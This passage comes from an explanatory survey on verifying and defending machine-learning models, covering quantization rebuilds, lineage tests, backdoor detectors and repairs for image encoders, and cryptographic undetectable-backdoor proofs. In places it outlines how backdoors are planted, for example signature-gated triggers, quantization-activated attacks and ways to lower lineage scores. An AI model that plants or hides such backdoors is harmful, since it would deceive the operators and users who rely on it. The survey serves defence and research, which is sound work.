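One setting was the precision of each tensor. Files with the same label, such as "Q4_K_M", can differ in this setting, and the publisher had kept some tensors at higher precision than the standard recipe does. For a model with 335 tensors, the standard recipe reproduced 260 and the publisher's recipe reproduced all of them. The other setting determines how the processor rounds when it computes a × b + c. Some builds round once, at the end, and others also round after the multiplication. This tiny difference can change which scale the search selects, and therefore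 the stored codes. In a separate test, rounding twice everywhere made all four file types identical on both kinds of processor. It raised perplexity, a measure of prediction error, from 10.744 to 10.750, which is within the margin of error.

The eighth file came from an older software version whose output also depends on the processor's instruction set, and none of the six configurations tested reproduced it. When Liu and Tsai recomputed an importance matrix from the same model and sample text, none of its 186 entries matched the published version exactly. The differences were tiny, but using the new matrix changed 141 of the 335 tensors. Publishers would therefore have to release the matrix itself for others to reproduce the file.

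Exact rebuilding matters because a looser comparison would leave room for tampering. Someone who does not know the build environment must accept the differences that occur between untampered builds. Liu and Tsai estimate that about two million small edits, scattered at random through a model with 1.5 billion weights, could pass as such differences. They also made a targeted edit to the stored vector for one word. This edit changed the model's answer to a simple question but stayed within the normal range on all three of their measures.

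One proposal is that whoever quantizes a model should sign a list of all the inputs. Independent volunteers could then rebuild the quantized file and post their results to a public log, which end users could read without rebuilding anything.

Even a perfect system of this kind would protect only against a dishonest quantizer. If the original weights contain a backdoor, an honest quantizer will convert them like any others, and every rebuild will match. Liu and Tsai explicitly exclude this case from their protection. It includes Mind the Gap, a 2025 attack in which the publisher prepares a full-precision model to misbehave only after quantization. An operator could test the original model and rebuild the quantized file without detecting the attack.

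Liu and Tsai ran all their rebuilding trials on language models, so the trials are weaker evidence about quantized image encoders. But publishers of GGUF assistants often keep the image encoder in a separate 16-bit file, and then the simpler tensor comparison should be enough.

### Parents that publishers declare

An operator who cannot rebuild a fine-tuned model has to start from its publisher's claims about it. On Hugging Face, publishers usually make these claims with a tag. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) describes how a tag that begins "base_model:finetune:" links a fine-tuned model to its parent's identifier. Such tags make it easy to draw family trees of thousands of models, but the links are only as reliable as the people who entered them. *modelDNA* (2026), which introduces a tool for checking parentage, describes this arrangement as "almost entirely on the honor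 system".

Horwitz, Shul and Hoshen (2024), in *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery*, found that more than 60% of models on Hugging Face had no information about their parent models. In *When Model Release Meets Model Reuse* (2026), a survey of people who publish and use models, 36% of publishers and 22% of users named missing links to parent models as an obstacle to tracing. The survey attributes the rarity of tracing to poor documentation rather than a lack of interest.

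The text of a model card sometimes identifies a model's parent when the tags are missing. *Auditing a Model-Hub Benchmark* (2026) tested this on 2,055 cases with a known parent, after removing the tags from the cards. The first model named in the card was the right parent in 54% of cases, compared with 44% for a method that predicted the parent from the network of links between models.

A declaration of a model's lineage can be wrong without being dishonest. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) gives as examples a forgotten entry, a mistaken entry and a re-upload by a third party. Lineage tests try to establish descent by examining the models themselves.

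### Testing descent from a model's answers

*Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) presents a test of whether one language model was fine-tuned from another, which requires only sending text to the models. It is based on the idea that fine-tuning changes a model only partly, so a fine-tuned model should agree with its parent more often than with unrelated models.

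The tester sends the same T unfinished sentences to the suspected parent f and the model in question g, and records the next token each considers most likely. The sentences avoid obvious continuations, which any two models would agree on. The agreement rate is

μ = (number of sentences where f and g choose the same token) / T.

A high rate of agreement between f and g is weak evidence that f is the parent, since unrelated models also agree quite often. Nikolić and colleagues therefore also measure g's agreement μᵢ with each of several control models known not to be its parents. For each control, the null hypothesis is that g agrees with f no more than with the control (μ ≤ μᵢ). They declare f the parent only if they can reject this hypothesis for every control.

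Suppose T is 1,000, g agrees with f on 60% of the sentences and with the closest control on 50%. A standard test for comparing two proportions gives

z = (0.60 − 0.50) / √(2 × 0.55 × 0.45 / 1,000) ≈ 4.5,

and chance alone would produce a gap this large about four times in a million. If the rates were 52% and 50%, z would be 0.9 and the probability 19%, so the test would not declare a relationship. Because each extra control is another opportunity for error, the test also applies a correction called Holm-Bonferroni. With ten controls, the smallest of the ten probabilities has to be below 0.5%, the next below 0.56%, and so on up to 5% for the largest.

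Nikolić and colleagues tried this on two collections from Hugging Face, one with 100 fine-tuned models of 1 to 4 billion weights and one with 383 smaller models. The tester had to identify the parent from among all the candidates. In the table, precision is the share of relationships the test reported that were real, and recall is the share of real relationships that the test found.

| Sentences per model | Larger models: precision | Larger models: recall | Smaller models: precision | Smaller models: recall |
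|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 100% | 81% | 95% | 56% |
| 1,000 | 99% | 86% | 94% | 68% |
| 2,000 | 98% | 89% | 92% | 77% |

Using more sentences revealed more of the real relationships but also produced more false ones, which is unusual for a statistical test. With enough data, the test can detect slight similarities between models that have no common ancestor, for example because their developers used similar training text. The 5% error limit accounts only for chance in the choice of sentences, and it assumes that descent is the only reason for unusual similarity.

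The choice of controls matters just as much. With only four randomly chosen controls, precision fell to 55% for the larger models and below 10% for the smaller ones, which included specialised models for medicine and programming. Two medical models will look suspiciously alike if a tester compares them against general-purpose controls.

An operator checking a publisher's claim has an easier task because the claim names one parent, and precision in that setting was close to 100%. The false parents in that experiment were mostly chosen at random, though, and a close relative of the true parent would be harder to rule out. Nikolić and colleagues also assume that whoever fine-tuned the model is not trying to defeat the test.

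Newer tests use more of the model's output. *Beyond QA Matching* (2026) compares how language models' answer probabilities change after small edits to the prompt, such as an extra space at the start. It identified the right parent in all 22 documented cases. In 15 of those, the parent was documented by structured evidence such as a base-model tag, so the benchmark partly depends on the declarations that such tests are meant to check.

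None of this transfers directly to an image encoder, which produces vectors and has no next token to compare. An operator could run Nikolić and colleagues' test on a whole assistant, but the result would mainly concern its language model.

### Reading descent from the weights

Anyone who has both checkpoints can compare the weights directly. The obvious method, calculating how similar the two sets of weights are, works well on ordinary fine-tuned models, but it depends on the order of the weights. If someone shuffles the hidden units inside a layer, along with their connections, the model will compute exactly the same function, but its weights will look quite different.

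Thakur and Khoury (2026), in *Training Leaves Traces*, found a measure that does not change when a network's hidden units are reordered. Most modern networks consist of residual blocks, each of which adds a correction to its input. In a simple block, one matrix W₁ maps the input to the hidden units and another, W₂, maps them back. Thakur and Khoury multiply the two to get M = W₂W₁. Reordering the hidden units rearranges the rows of W₁ and the columns of W₂ in the same way, so the product stays the same.

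The product has a complication of its own. Training tends to give M a strong component along the identity matrix I, even in networks with nothing else in common. Thakur and Khoury subtract it:

R = M − (tr(M)/d) · I,

where d is the width of the matrix and tr(M) is the sum of its diagonal. They call the remainder, scaled to length 1, a centered residual signature.

A small example shows why the subtraction helps. Suppose one model has the block (−2, 1; 0, −4), where the semicolon separates the rows, and an unrelated model has (−2, −2; 0, −4). Their cosine similarity is 0.80, which could suggest that the models are related. Both diagonals sum to −6, so centering subtracts −3 · I from each block and leaves (1, 1; 0, −1) and (1, −2; 0, −1), whose similarity is exactly zero. The effect is smaller in real networks. For independent GPT-2-style models, centering reduced the average similarity from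 0.027 to 0.0015.

The lineage score is the average similarity of the signatures over matching blocks, so it is 1 for identical models and close to 0 for unrelated ones. In experiments on small language models with about 30 million weights, quantized copies scored 0.999 and fine-tuned copies 0.980. Copies with up to 70% of their weights removed scored at least 0.855. Scores never exceeded 0.004 for independently trained models or for models trained from scratch to imitate another model's answers, because imitation reproduces behaviour without copying weights.

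Thakur and Khoury also compared Meta's LLaMA-2-7B with ten public models. Meta's own chat version scored 0.995 and Vicuna, from the family that supplied LLaVA's language model, 0.996. CodeLlama, which Meta trained much further on computer code, scored only 0.336. Seven models with no known connection to LLaMA-2 scored at most 0.0004. (The paper's text gives a lower limit for these seven than its own table does, but even the higher figure is hundreds of times smaller than CodeLlama's.)

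The gap is wide, but seven unrelated models are a small sample for a formal claim. The method classifies two models as related if their score exceeds that of every unrelated model. With n unrelated models, the smallest error probability it can justify is 1/(n + 1), which is 12.5% for seven, however large the gap. Thakur and Khoury acknowledge that many model families have few independent members to compare against. They also found that an attacker could train a small network to lower its score to the level of unrelated models, with a performance loss of about 1.5%.

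The score is symmetric, so it can show that two checkpoints share an ancestor but not which came first. It also requires both to have the same depth and width.

### Family trees of image encoders

In 2024, Horwitz and colleagues introduced MoTHer, a method that reconstructs a whole family tree of models from their weights. Of the lineage methods, it has the most direct evidence on image encoders. Many unrelated encoders, including CLIP, DINO and MAE, have versions that share the same architecture, so a checkpoint's parent cannot be identified from the file's layout.

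MoTHer first measures the distance between each pair of models by averaging the difference between their weights over all layers. A model is usually closer to its parent than to its siblings. If two siblings each moved a distance r from the parent in unrelated directions, they are about 1.4r from each other. For models with low-rank adapters merged into their weights, MoTHer uses the rank of the difference instead. Merging a rank-8 adapter into a weight matrix makes it differ from the parent's by a rank of at most 8, while two such siblings can differ by a rank of up to 16.

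Distance alone does not show which of two models is the parent. For that, Horwitz and colleagues use kurtosis, a measure of how many extreme values a set of numbers contains:

k = E[(w − m)⁴] / (E[(w − m)²])²,

where w is a weight, m is the average weight in the layer and E stands for the average over the layer. They found that it generally rises during broad pretraining and falls during fine-tuning on a narrower task, so the model with the higher value is probably the parent. The user has to specify which kind of training took place. A standard algorithm then finds the tree that fits the distances and directions best.

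Each of the main tests used 105 vision transformers from five unrelated roots, including MAE and DINO. MoTHer placed every model correctly when the adapters had different ranks, and 96% of them when the ranks were all the same. It placed 94% correctly after full fine-tuning and 83% in a mixed collection. Quantizing half the models reduced accuracy by less than one percentage point. In a test on five versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion, whose order the publishers had documented, MoTHer got one link wrong.

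Horwitz and colleagues trained most of these models themselves, with known parents and fairly uniform methods, so accuracy might be lower on a random selection of public encoders. They also gave the software the number of families. But an operator who only wants to know whether a downloaded encoder is closer to DINO or MAE has a much easier problem, and MoTHer separated the families without error.

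The methods have been through quite different tests:

| Method | What the tester needs | Tests on image models | Tests on language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tensor hashes and exact rebuilding (Liu and Tsai) | The original weights and every setting | None | Several models of up to 7 billion weights |
| Agreement between answers (Nikolić and colleagues) | Access to send text, and suitable controls | None | More than 600 models of up to 4 billion weights |
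| Centered residual signatures (Thakur and Khoury) | Both sets of weights, with equal depth and width | Lineage on a small ResNet-18 network; only the underlying identity pattern on a vision transformer | Small GPT-2-style models and public models of about 7 billion weights |
| Family trees from weights (Horwitz and colleagues) | All the weights, and the kind of training | Vision transformers, a ResNet-50 family and Stable Diffusion | None in the main experiments |

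### What descent from a known parent implies

A lineage test is a poor way to detect tampering. If a republisher adds a backdoor to CLIP and uploads the result, that model is still a descendant of CLIP, and a good test should recognise it as one. Thakur and Khoury did not try their method on a backdoored model, but they designed the score to stay high when someone changes the weights.

Knowing a model's parent is more informative when the parent is faulty. If researchers discover a backdoor in a popular encoder, a company that searches its bills of materials for the encoder's hash will miss any fine-tuned copies. Lineage tests can help find them. Nikolić and colleagues consider a similar case for language models, and point out that the tester can query the faulty parent and the controls once and reuse their outputs for every model it checks.

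Fine-tuned models can also inherit weaknesses other than backdoors. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* cites evidence that hostile prompts developed against a pretrained language model work better on its fine-tuned descendants than prompts developed against unrelated models.

A company that finds a descendant of a compromised encoder still has to determine whether the fault survived the later training. Only an exact match answers this without testing. If all 391 tensors of a frozen encoder match the compromised original, the company has the same encoder, including its backdoor.

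## Testing and repairing the encoder itself

An encoder with a valid signature can still contain a backdoor if an attacker poisoned the publisher's training data. Researchers who build backdoor detectors therefore want operators to test the encoder itself, whoever signed it. *DeDe* (Hou, Li and Yao, 2024) describes the problem for a user who has downloaded an encoder that works well. This user has only the weights and the embeddings they produce, and knows nothing about the training data or how the publisher trained the encoder.

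An ordinary accuracy test helps little, because these attacks leave the embeddings of ordinary images almost unchanged. Adding random patterns to the test photographs would not help much either, because even a full-colour patch of 3 by 3 pixels has 2²¹⁶ (about 10⁶⁵) possible versions, and the tester would also have to guess where to put it. A backdoor may respond to many similar patterns, but the tester still needs a way to search for one instead of guessing.

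### Detectors made for classifiers

For each class, Neural Cleanse, a well-known backdoor detector for classifiers, looks for the smallest pattern that makes the classifier assign that class to any image. If one class needs a much smaller pattern than the others, an attacker has probably chosen it as the target. Neural Cleanse measures how far that class stands out with an anomaly index, and flags the classifier if the index is above 2.

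Neural Cleanse searches through a model's classes, and an encoder has none, so the tester must train a classifier on the encoder and test that instead. BadEncoder (2021) did this with three classifiers built on backdoored encoders. The anomaly index was 1.94 for traffic signs, 1.34 for house numbers and 1.25 for everyday objects, too low to flag any of the three backdoors, even though each classifier included the attacker's target class.

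Feng, Tao and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Backdoors in Pre-trained Encoders*, had slightly more success. They altered an encoder so that it represented triggered images like a house number with the digit one, then trained three classifiers on it. Neural Cleanse flagged only the house-number classifier, with an index of 2.18, compared with 1.49 for traffic signs and 1.23 for everyday objects. A second detector, ABS, also flagged only that one. The other two had no class for the digit one, so neither detector had a target to find. A tester who works this way has to guess which task the attacker had in mind, and the two studies' different results for house numbers suggest that even a correct guess may not be enough. When an operator uses CLIP without training a head, there is no classifier to test.

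MNTD, another detector, is a classifier trained on many "shadow" models, some clean and some backdoored, to tell the two kinds apart. BadEncoder trained 200 clean and 200 backdoored shadow classifiers and tested the resulting detector on 20 new classifiers, half of them built on an altered encoder. Its accuracy was 50%, the same as guessing. A version adapted to encoders, using 400 shadow encoders, had an average accuracy of 52% on six test encoders.

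They acknowledged that more shadow models might give better results, since MNTD's developers had used up to 2,048 of each kind. But Feng and colleagues cite a training time of 48 hours for one backdoored encoder, so training 2,048 of them would take a single machine about 11 years.

BadEncoder also tested PatchGuard, a defense that guarantees a minimum accuracy no matter what small patch someone adds to an image. PatchGuard reduced the attack's success rate to between 46% and 60%, but the accuracy it could guarantee was 0% on all three tasks. That guarantee is pessimistic because it allows for a different patch on each image, whereas a backdoor uses the same patch on every image.

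### Searching for the smallest trigger

Feng and colleagues developed a detector called DECREE that needs no classes. It relies on a side effect of the backdoor, which gives all triggered images nearly the same embedding, whatever they show. On one backdoored encoder, the average cosine similarity between 1,024 random photographs was 0.24, and adding the trigger raised it to 0.99. On a clean encoder, the same trigger raised it only from 0.22 to 0.29.

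DECREE searches for a pattern that has this effect:

1. The tester collects some ordinary images, without labels. The software starts with a random pattern t and a mask m, which sets how opaque the pattern is at each pixel, from 0 (invisible) to 1 (solid).
2. It adds the pattern to every image x in a batch to get x′ = (1 − m)·x + m·t.
3. It runs the altered images through the encoder and computes the average similarity between their embeddings.
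4. It adjusts t and m to make the pattern as small as possible while keeping the average similarity above 0.99.
5. It divides the size of the final pattern by the largest size possible for an image of those dimensions, and flags the encoder if the result is below 0.1.

The search can also succeed on a clean encoder, because a solid pattern that covers the whole picture makes every image identical. The evidence for a backdoor is therefore that the pattern is small. On a 32-by-32-pixel image, the threshold corresponds to about 102 solid pixels, or roughly a 10-by-10 square.

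Feng and colleagues tested DECREE on 444 encoders. It found 330 of the 333 with backdoors and wrongly flagged two of the 111 clean ones. The three it missed were CLIP encoders whose backdoors used captions as the target. One label can appear in several captions, such as "a picture of truck" and "a nice photo of truck", so the triggered embeddings were less tightly grouped.

On ten small encoders, a DECREE scan took 15 to 20 seconds. The older detectors took 2 to 10 minutes, after more than an hour of training classifiers. DECREE could also separate clean from backdoored encoders using images from a different collection, so it did not need the publisher's training data.

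These results are good, but the test set contained only strong backdoors with visible patches. Feng and colleagues included encoders with an image as the target only if the attack succeeded at least 99% of the time, and set a minimum strength for the others. They also found that DECREE might miss stealthier attacks and triggers spread across the whole image. Researchers have since designed attacks to pass tests of this kind. Finding a very small pattern is therefore a good reason to reject an encoder, but failing to find one is weak evidence that the encoder is clean.

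### Checking each image as it arrives

Most newer detectors examine incoming images instead of scanning the encoder in advance. This removes the need to search for the trigger, because an attacker has to supply it to use the backdoor. But the operator has to check every image, and may not learn about the backdoor until someone tries to exploit it.

BackdoorIDS, which Huang and colleagues introduced in 2026, needs only the image and the encoder. It divides the image into 256 blocks and masks one more block at a time, in random order, until three quarters are hidden. It then computes an embedding for each of the roughly 190 versions.

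The embedding of an ordinary image changes gradually as more of its blocks are masked. With a triggered image, the encoder responds almost entirely to the trigger, so masking other blocks has little effect at first. Once the mask covers enough of the trigger, the backdoor stops working and the embedding changes abruptly to reflect the rest of the image.

To detect the jump, the software measures the average distance between the first five embeddings and multiplies it by a fixed factor to get a radius. It then groups embeddings that are within that radius of their neighbours. Huang and colleagues use a factor of 50 for CLIP. If the first five embeddings of a triggered image are 0.001 apart on average, the radius is 0.05, and a later jump of 0.3 splits the embeddings into two groups. If the first five embeddings of an ordinary image are 0.01 apart on average, the radius is 0.5, and all of its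 embeddings stay in one group. The software flags any image with more than one group.

Huang and colleagues tested it on four attacks, BadEncoder, BadVision, BadCLIP and DRUPE. DRUPE is a successor to BadEncoder that makes triggered embeddings harder to distinguish from ordinary ones. In each test set, 5% of the images contained a trigger. The last column of the table gives accuracy on ordinary images before and after adding the detector, counting each false alarm as an error. For BadVision, it gives a caption-quality score instead.

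| Attack | Triggered images flagged | Ordinary images flagged | Ordinary performance, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadEncoder | 95.8% | 17.4% | 79.1 → 65.7 |
| DRUPE | 82.8% | 19.2% | 75.0 → 56.0 |
| BadCLIP on a ResNet-50 encoder | 93.1% | 28.4% | 57.5 → 42.5 |
| BadCLIP on a vision transformer | 95.8% | 25.8% | 61.4 → 46.9 |
| BadVision on LLaVA-1.5 | 97.0% | 23.8% | 85.3 → 68.7 |

The detection rates are high, and the DRUPE figure understates the protection, because fewer than half of the triggered images that the detector missed activated the backdoor. False alarms are a much bigger problem than missed attacks. If one image in 10,000 contained a BadVision trigger, a service that received a million images would catch 97 of the 100 attacks but also flag about 238,000 ordinary images. No operator could have people review that many, and rejecting them automatically would make the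 product worse. Huang and colleagues consider the loss acceptable for the added security. They also report that basing the radius on more than five embeddings can bring false alarms close to zero while still catching more attacks than rival detectors do. An operator would probably need a setting like that.

Checking an image took 0.03 seconds on the smallest encoders and 3.2 seconds on LLaVA, which took 9.9 seconds to produce an answer. On the vision transformer that BadCLIP had altered, the detector stopped working when JPEG quality fell below 40 out of 100, so a service that compresses uploads heavily would have to check them before compressing them.

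### Comparing what the encoder sees with the image

Other detectors check whether an embedding matches the image it came from. If a photograph shows a bus but its embedding represents a banana, the mismatch reveals a problem, whatever the trigger looks like. DeDe, a detector by Hou, Li and Yao, trains a network, called a decoder, to redraw images from their embeddings, and flags any image that differs too much from its redrawn version.

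*DEFUSE* (Chen, Gui and colleagues, 2026) uses a large pretrained image generator for the redrawing. An embedding leaves out details such as the exact position of objects, so even a good reconstruction can differ from the original in most of its pixels. The method therefore runs both pictures through a second, trusted encoder and compares the two embeddings. By default, it raises the alarm if their cosine similarity is below 0.1.

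In tests on seven attacks, including four that poisoned the training data, DEFUSE found between 76% and 98% of triggered images, and between 77% and 92% of the images it flagged contained a trigger. In a harder test, only 1% of the images were triggered, and each detector could reject at most 10% of all images. Almost every detector failed, though DEFUSE and one other detector stopped most attacks of one type, which poisoned CLIP's image-text pairs. Operators will usually face conditions closer to the harder test, or worse, since triggered images are likely to be rare.

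Published detection rates can depend heavily on the test conditions. DeDe caught 89% of BadEncoder's triggered images in Huang and colleagues' tests but 69% in DEFUSE's. Chen and colleagues attribute DeDe's poor results to their use of images 224 pixels wide, which are harder to redraw than the 64-pixel images in the original study. They also report that DECREE found only 0.1% of BadEncoder's triggered images. That figure is hard to compare with DECREE's near-perfect score in 2023, when the task was to classify whole encoders. Both studies compared rival detectors with the researchers' own, which they had reason to tune more carefully.

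A related method from several of the same researchers avoids redrawing. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *The Platonic Defense*, start from the observation that large encoders trained independently tend to agree about which images are similar. They run each image through the suspect encoder and one or more trusted encoders, and a small network scores how well the embeddings fit together. To train it, they use matched embeddings from the same clean image and mismatched ones from different images, so they need neither labels nor examples of triggered images. The score is

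S = α · (average cosine similarity between the suspect's vector and each reference vector) + β,

where the network first converts all the embeddings to vectors of the same length, and training sets α and β. A low score suggests a backdoor.

They also prove that, for an ideal score, the average gap between matched and mismatched embeddings is at least the mutual information between the suspect encoder's embeddings and the trusted ones, which measures how much one set reveals about the other. The more the two encoders have in common, the more clearly a mismatch should show. But the proof assumes embeddings are mismatched at random, while an attacker can choose the target. If the attacker makes one speed-limit sign look like a slightly different one, the suspect and trusted encoders will disagree much less than if the attacker made a bus look like a banana.

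An operator who has a trusted encoder might use it in the product instead of the suspect one. Using it only as a check makes more sense when the suspect encoder is better at the operator's task, for example because its publisher trained it on pathology slides. The two encoders should also be trained on different data. If both publishers collected the same poisoned pictures from the web, the encoders could agree on the wrong answer.

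### Distilling a clean copy

If a test flags the encoder and no clean version exists, the operator can try to repair it. Plain fine-tuning is the simplest method, but it starts from the weights that contain the backdoor. *Mutual Information Guided Backdoor Mitigation for Pre-trained Encoders* (Han, Sun and colleagues, 2024) presents MIMIC, a method that uses distillation to train a new network (the student) to imitate the suspect encoder (the teacher) on a small set of clean images. The student has the same design as the teacher but starts with random weights. Because the images contain no trigger, the backdoor should stay inactive while the student learns.

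In practice, imitating the embeddings was not enough to leave the backdoor behind. When Han and colleagues trained a student that way, the attack still succeeded 69% of the time. Such a student can apparently pick up the teacher's response to a trigger it has never seen. MIMIC therefore also makes the student pay attention to the same parts of each image as the teacher does, layer by layer. It minimises

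L = L₀ + λ₁L₁ + λ₂L₂,

where λ₁ and λ₂ set the relative weight of the terms. L₀ measures the difference between the student's embeddings and the teacher's. L₁ is the ordinary contrastive training objective, so the student also learns from the images directly. L₂ compares the two networks' attention maps, which show where in the image each layer responds most strongly.

MIMIC sets each layer's weight in L₂ by estimating the mutual information between the layer's output on clean images and the final embedding. Each layer receives its input from the one before, so the mutual information can't fall from one layer to the next and is highest in the last layers. MIMIC gives those layers more weight because Han and colleagues expect them to contain most of the useful knowledge. On triggered images, the mutual information stayed close to zero throughout the network they measured.

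MIMIC was tested on small image encoders with 2,000 clean images, which is 4% of the pretraining data in the main set-up. The table averages results for BadEncoder over six combinations of encoder and task, and includes three of the seven methods MIMIC was compared with.

| Repair method | Ordinary accuracy | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.3% | 97.7% |
| Unlearning the trigger that DECREE finds | 68.7% | 78.1% |
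| Neural Attention Distillation, with a fine-tuned copy as teacher | 71.5% | 18.7% |
| MEDIC, which also starts with an untrained student | 65.8% | 14.0% |
| MIMIC | 76.8% | 8.1% |

The repair lowered accuracy by 2 to 4 points in four of the six classifiers. The two house-number classifiers improved by about 7 points each, which is the only reason average accuracy did not fall. After repair, the attack success rate ranged from 0.8% to 18.1%. Han and colleagues point out that some of these successes would occur even without a backdoor, because a clean classifier also assigns the target label to some triggered images by mistake.

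DECREE does poorly as a repair tool even though it detects the same backdoors well. A rough approximation of the trigger may be enough to show that a backdoor exists, but training the encoder to ignore that approximation can leave its response to the real trigger intact.

MIMIC also reduced attack success when a quarter of the supposedly clean images were poisoned, which is reassuring for operators who cannot inspect every image. It is practical for a small specialised encoder, but repairing CLIP this way would take the resources of a publisher or a well-funded laboratory. An operator would have to train the encoder from scratch, the expense it avoided by downloading one. If CLIP needed the same proportion of clean data, the operator would also have to find 16 million image-text pairs.

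### Replacing an encoder in every product at once

Freezing the encoder lets one fault reach many products, but it can also make the fault easier to remove. If five classifiers share an encoder, the company can replace it once and keep the five heads, provided the new encoder gives ordinary images nearly the same embeddings as the old one. A head gives similar scores to similar embeddings. This lets it inherit a backdoor, but it also means the head should make the same decision with the new encoder on every image that was not close to the decision boundary.

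MIMIC's L₀ term trains the student for this kind of similarity, but Han and colleagues measured accuracy with classifiers built on the repaired encoder. Their figures therefore don't measure how well heads trained on the old encoder would work with the repaired one. An operator would have to repeat its tests before switching, and an image search service would probably have to rebuild its index.

A replacement can also be harder to fool than the original. Let φ₀ be the original encoder and φ the new one, which starts from the same weights. For each training image x, the software searches for the small change δ that disturbs the embedding most, and then trains the new encoder to give the altered image the embedding that the original gave the unaltered one. It minimises the average over the training images of

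max ‖φ(x + δ) − φ₀(x)‖²,

where the maximum is over all changes that alter no pixel by more than a set amount. Schlarmann and colleagues applied this idea to CLIP in 2024. The connector or head can stay as it was, because the new encoder learns to reproduce the embeddings that those parts expect.

Hardening mainly defends against the misleading images that anyone can prepare for an untampered public encoder. It might also weaken a backdoor with a faint trigger, like BadVision's, if the training covered image changes at least as large as the trigger. BadEncoder's trigger, a white square in the corner of the image, is a much larger change, so there is no reason to expect hardening to protect against it. Hardening also usually reduces accuracy on ordinary images somewhat. Unless the operator does the training itself, it also has to check the origin of the hardened encoder it downloads.

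### Tests for operators and tests for laboratories

These methods differ greatly in what they demand of the tester.

| Method | What the tester needs | Who could realistically use it |
|---|---|---|
| DECREE | The weights, some unlabelled images and a graphics processor | Most operators, once for each encoder |
| BackdoorIDS | About 190 embeddings for every image | Operators with few images, or those who check a sample |
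| Platonic defence | Trusted encoders, clean images and a small network to train | Operators with machine-learning engineers |
| DEFUSE | A large image generator to fine-tune for each suspect encoder, then run on every image | Research laboratories and large security teams |
| MNTD | Hundreds or thousands of specially trained encoders | Laboratories |
| MIMIC | Clean images and the means to train an encoder from scratch | Operators with small encoders; otherwise publishers and laboratories |

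DECREE is the most sensible starting point for an operator who has the encoder's weights, because one scan takes little time and covers every product that uses the frozen encoder. Operators who reach an encoder only through an API cannot run DECREE, because it has to trace how each pixel affects the embedding. They could use BackdoorIDS or the Platonic defence, which work from embeddings alone, although BackdoorIDS would multiply the number of API calls by about 190.

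Operators that use detectors to examine images need a plan for false alarms. A hospital could send flagged slides to a pathologist who would have looked at them anyway, but a vehicle cannot stop for a quarter of the signs it passes. An operator that suspects a particular set of images, for example after a series of strange errors, can run a slow detector on those alone.

The expensive tests are easier to justify for a widely used encoder, because a laboratory could test CLIP once and publish a signed result for every operator using the identical file. Operators who have fine-tuned the encoder would need a new test.

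### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

The detectors described so far depend on the attacker leaving a pattern to find. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir prove that an attacker can avoid leaving one. They give two constructions, which differ in what they assume the tester can see.

The first works on any classifier and uses a digital signature, the same tool that publishers use to sign models. Suppose f is the clean model. The attacker builds a model g that treats part of each input as a message and another part as a signature on it. These could be small variations in pixel values that nobody would notice. The model computes

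g(x) = the attacker's answer, if the signature in x is valid; f(x), otherwise.

The attacker has the private key and can slightly alter any image so that it contains a valid signature. A tester without the key would have to forge one to activate the backdoor. If forging signatures is infeasible, as cryptographers assume, then a tester who can only send inputs and read the answers cannot find an input on which g and f differ with any realistic amount of computing power. Someone with the weights might notice the part of the network that checks signatures.

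Even a tester who has the weights and the training data cannot detect the second construction. It applies to models that learn over random features, in which the software chooses part of the network at random and trains the rest. The attacker uses the prescribed training algorithm and data, and tampers only with the random numbers. The proof again relies on standard cryptographic assumptions.

The two results rule out any efficient test that approves clean models and reliably rejects every backdoored one, so an operator cannot treat a clean scan as proof that a model has no backdoor. But both results concern classifiers and other models that learn from labelled data, and the stronger one covers a kind of model much simpler than CLIP. Neither shows that any published encoder contains an undetectable backdoor, and DECREE's results show that researchers can find many backdoors made without cryptography.

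A defender may be able to remove a backdoor without finding it. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models: Backdoor Removal without Detection* (Goldwasser, Shafer, Vafa and Vaikuntanathan, 2025) takes this approach. For example, suppose the right answer for any whole number x from 0 to 100 is the remainder when 3x is divided by 101. A model gives the right answer for every number except 7, where an attacker has planted a false one. To get the answer for 7, the user picks a random number r from 0 to 100, asks the model about 7 + r and about r, and subtracts the second answer from the first, with all arithmetic done modulo 101. If r is 50, the answers are 70 and 49, and their difference is the correct answer, 21. The method fails only if r is 0 or 7, a chance of 2 in 101, and the user can repeat it with other random numbers and take the most common result.

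The user removed the backdoor without knowing where it was or whether there was one. This works because the right answers follow a simple rule, which lets the user reconstruct one answer from two others. But photographs of stop signs follow no such rule, and adding two photographs does not produce a third that the encoder would recognise. MIMIC can also repair an encoder without knowing the trigger, but the evidence for it is only experimental.

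The operator can also compare the encoder with a trusted copy. The cryptographic proofs do not rule this out, because they concern what a tester can learn by studying or querying a model. If the operator has the original file, comparing hashes reveals any change, even if no tester could find an image that the two versions treat differently. Like signatures, this does not help against a dishonest trainer, who never released a clean version.

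An honest publisher with poisoned data also has no clean copy to offer, but the proofs do not cover that case. Both constructions require someone to tamper with the model or its training rather than plant pictures on the web. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026) makes the same distinction in its title. The 2022 results therefore leave open whether a better detector could find every backdoor that comes from poisoned data.

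## Whether a backdoor survives fine-tuning

If fine-tuning erased backdoors, operators could simply train a downloaded encoder on their own clean data, without needing to know whether anyone had tampered with it. *Dormant Backdoor* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) says the prevailing view among researchers is that fine-tuning does erase them, and cites *Fine-Tuning Is All You Need to Mitigate Backdoor Attacks* (Sha and colleagues, 2022).

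Other researchers have built backdoors that survive fine-tuning. In *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models*, Kurita, Michel and Neubig (2020) concluded from experiments on language models that users need a way to verify that downloaded weights are genuine. If they are right, an operator's safety depends mainly on where the encoder came from, whether or not the operator fine-tunes it.

### Retraining only the later layers

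An operator who freezes the whole encoder cannot remove a backdoor from it. The backdoor can still fail if the new head does not respond to it, but in BadEncoder, Jia and colleagues trained heads on backdoored encoders and found that they nearly always responded.

The earliest experiment on this question gave a weaker result. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) trained a detector of US traffic signs to misclassify any sign with a certain pattern about the size of a Post-it note. They then adapted the detector to Swedish signs, as an unsuspecting operator might. They kept the convolutional layers, which extract visual features, and retrained the three later layers from scratch on clean Swedish images. For comparison, they did the same with a US detector that had no backdoor.

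| Swedish detector built on | Accuracy on clean images | Accuracy on triggered images |
|---|---|---|
| Honest US detector | 72.7% | 70.2% |
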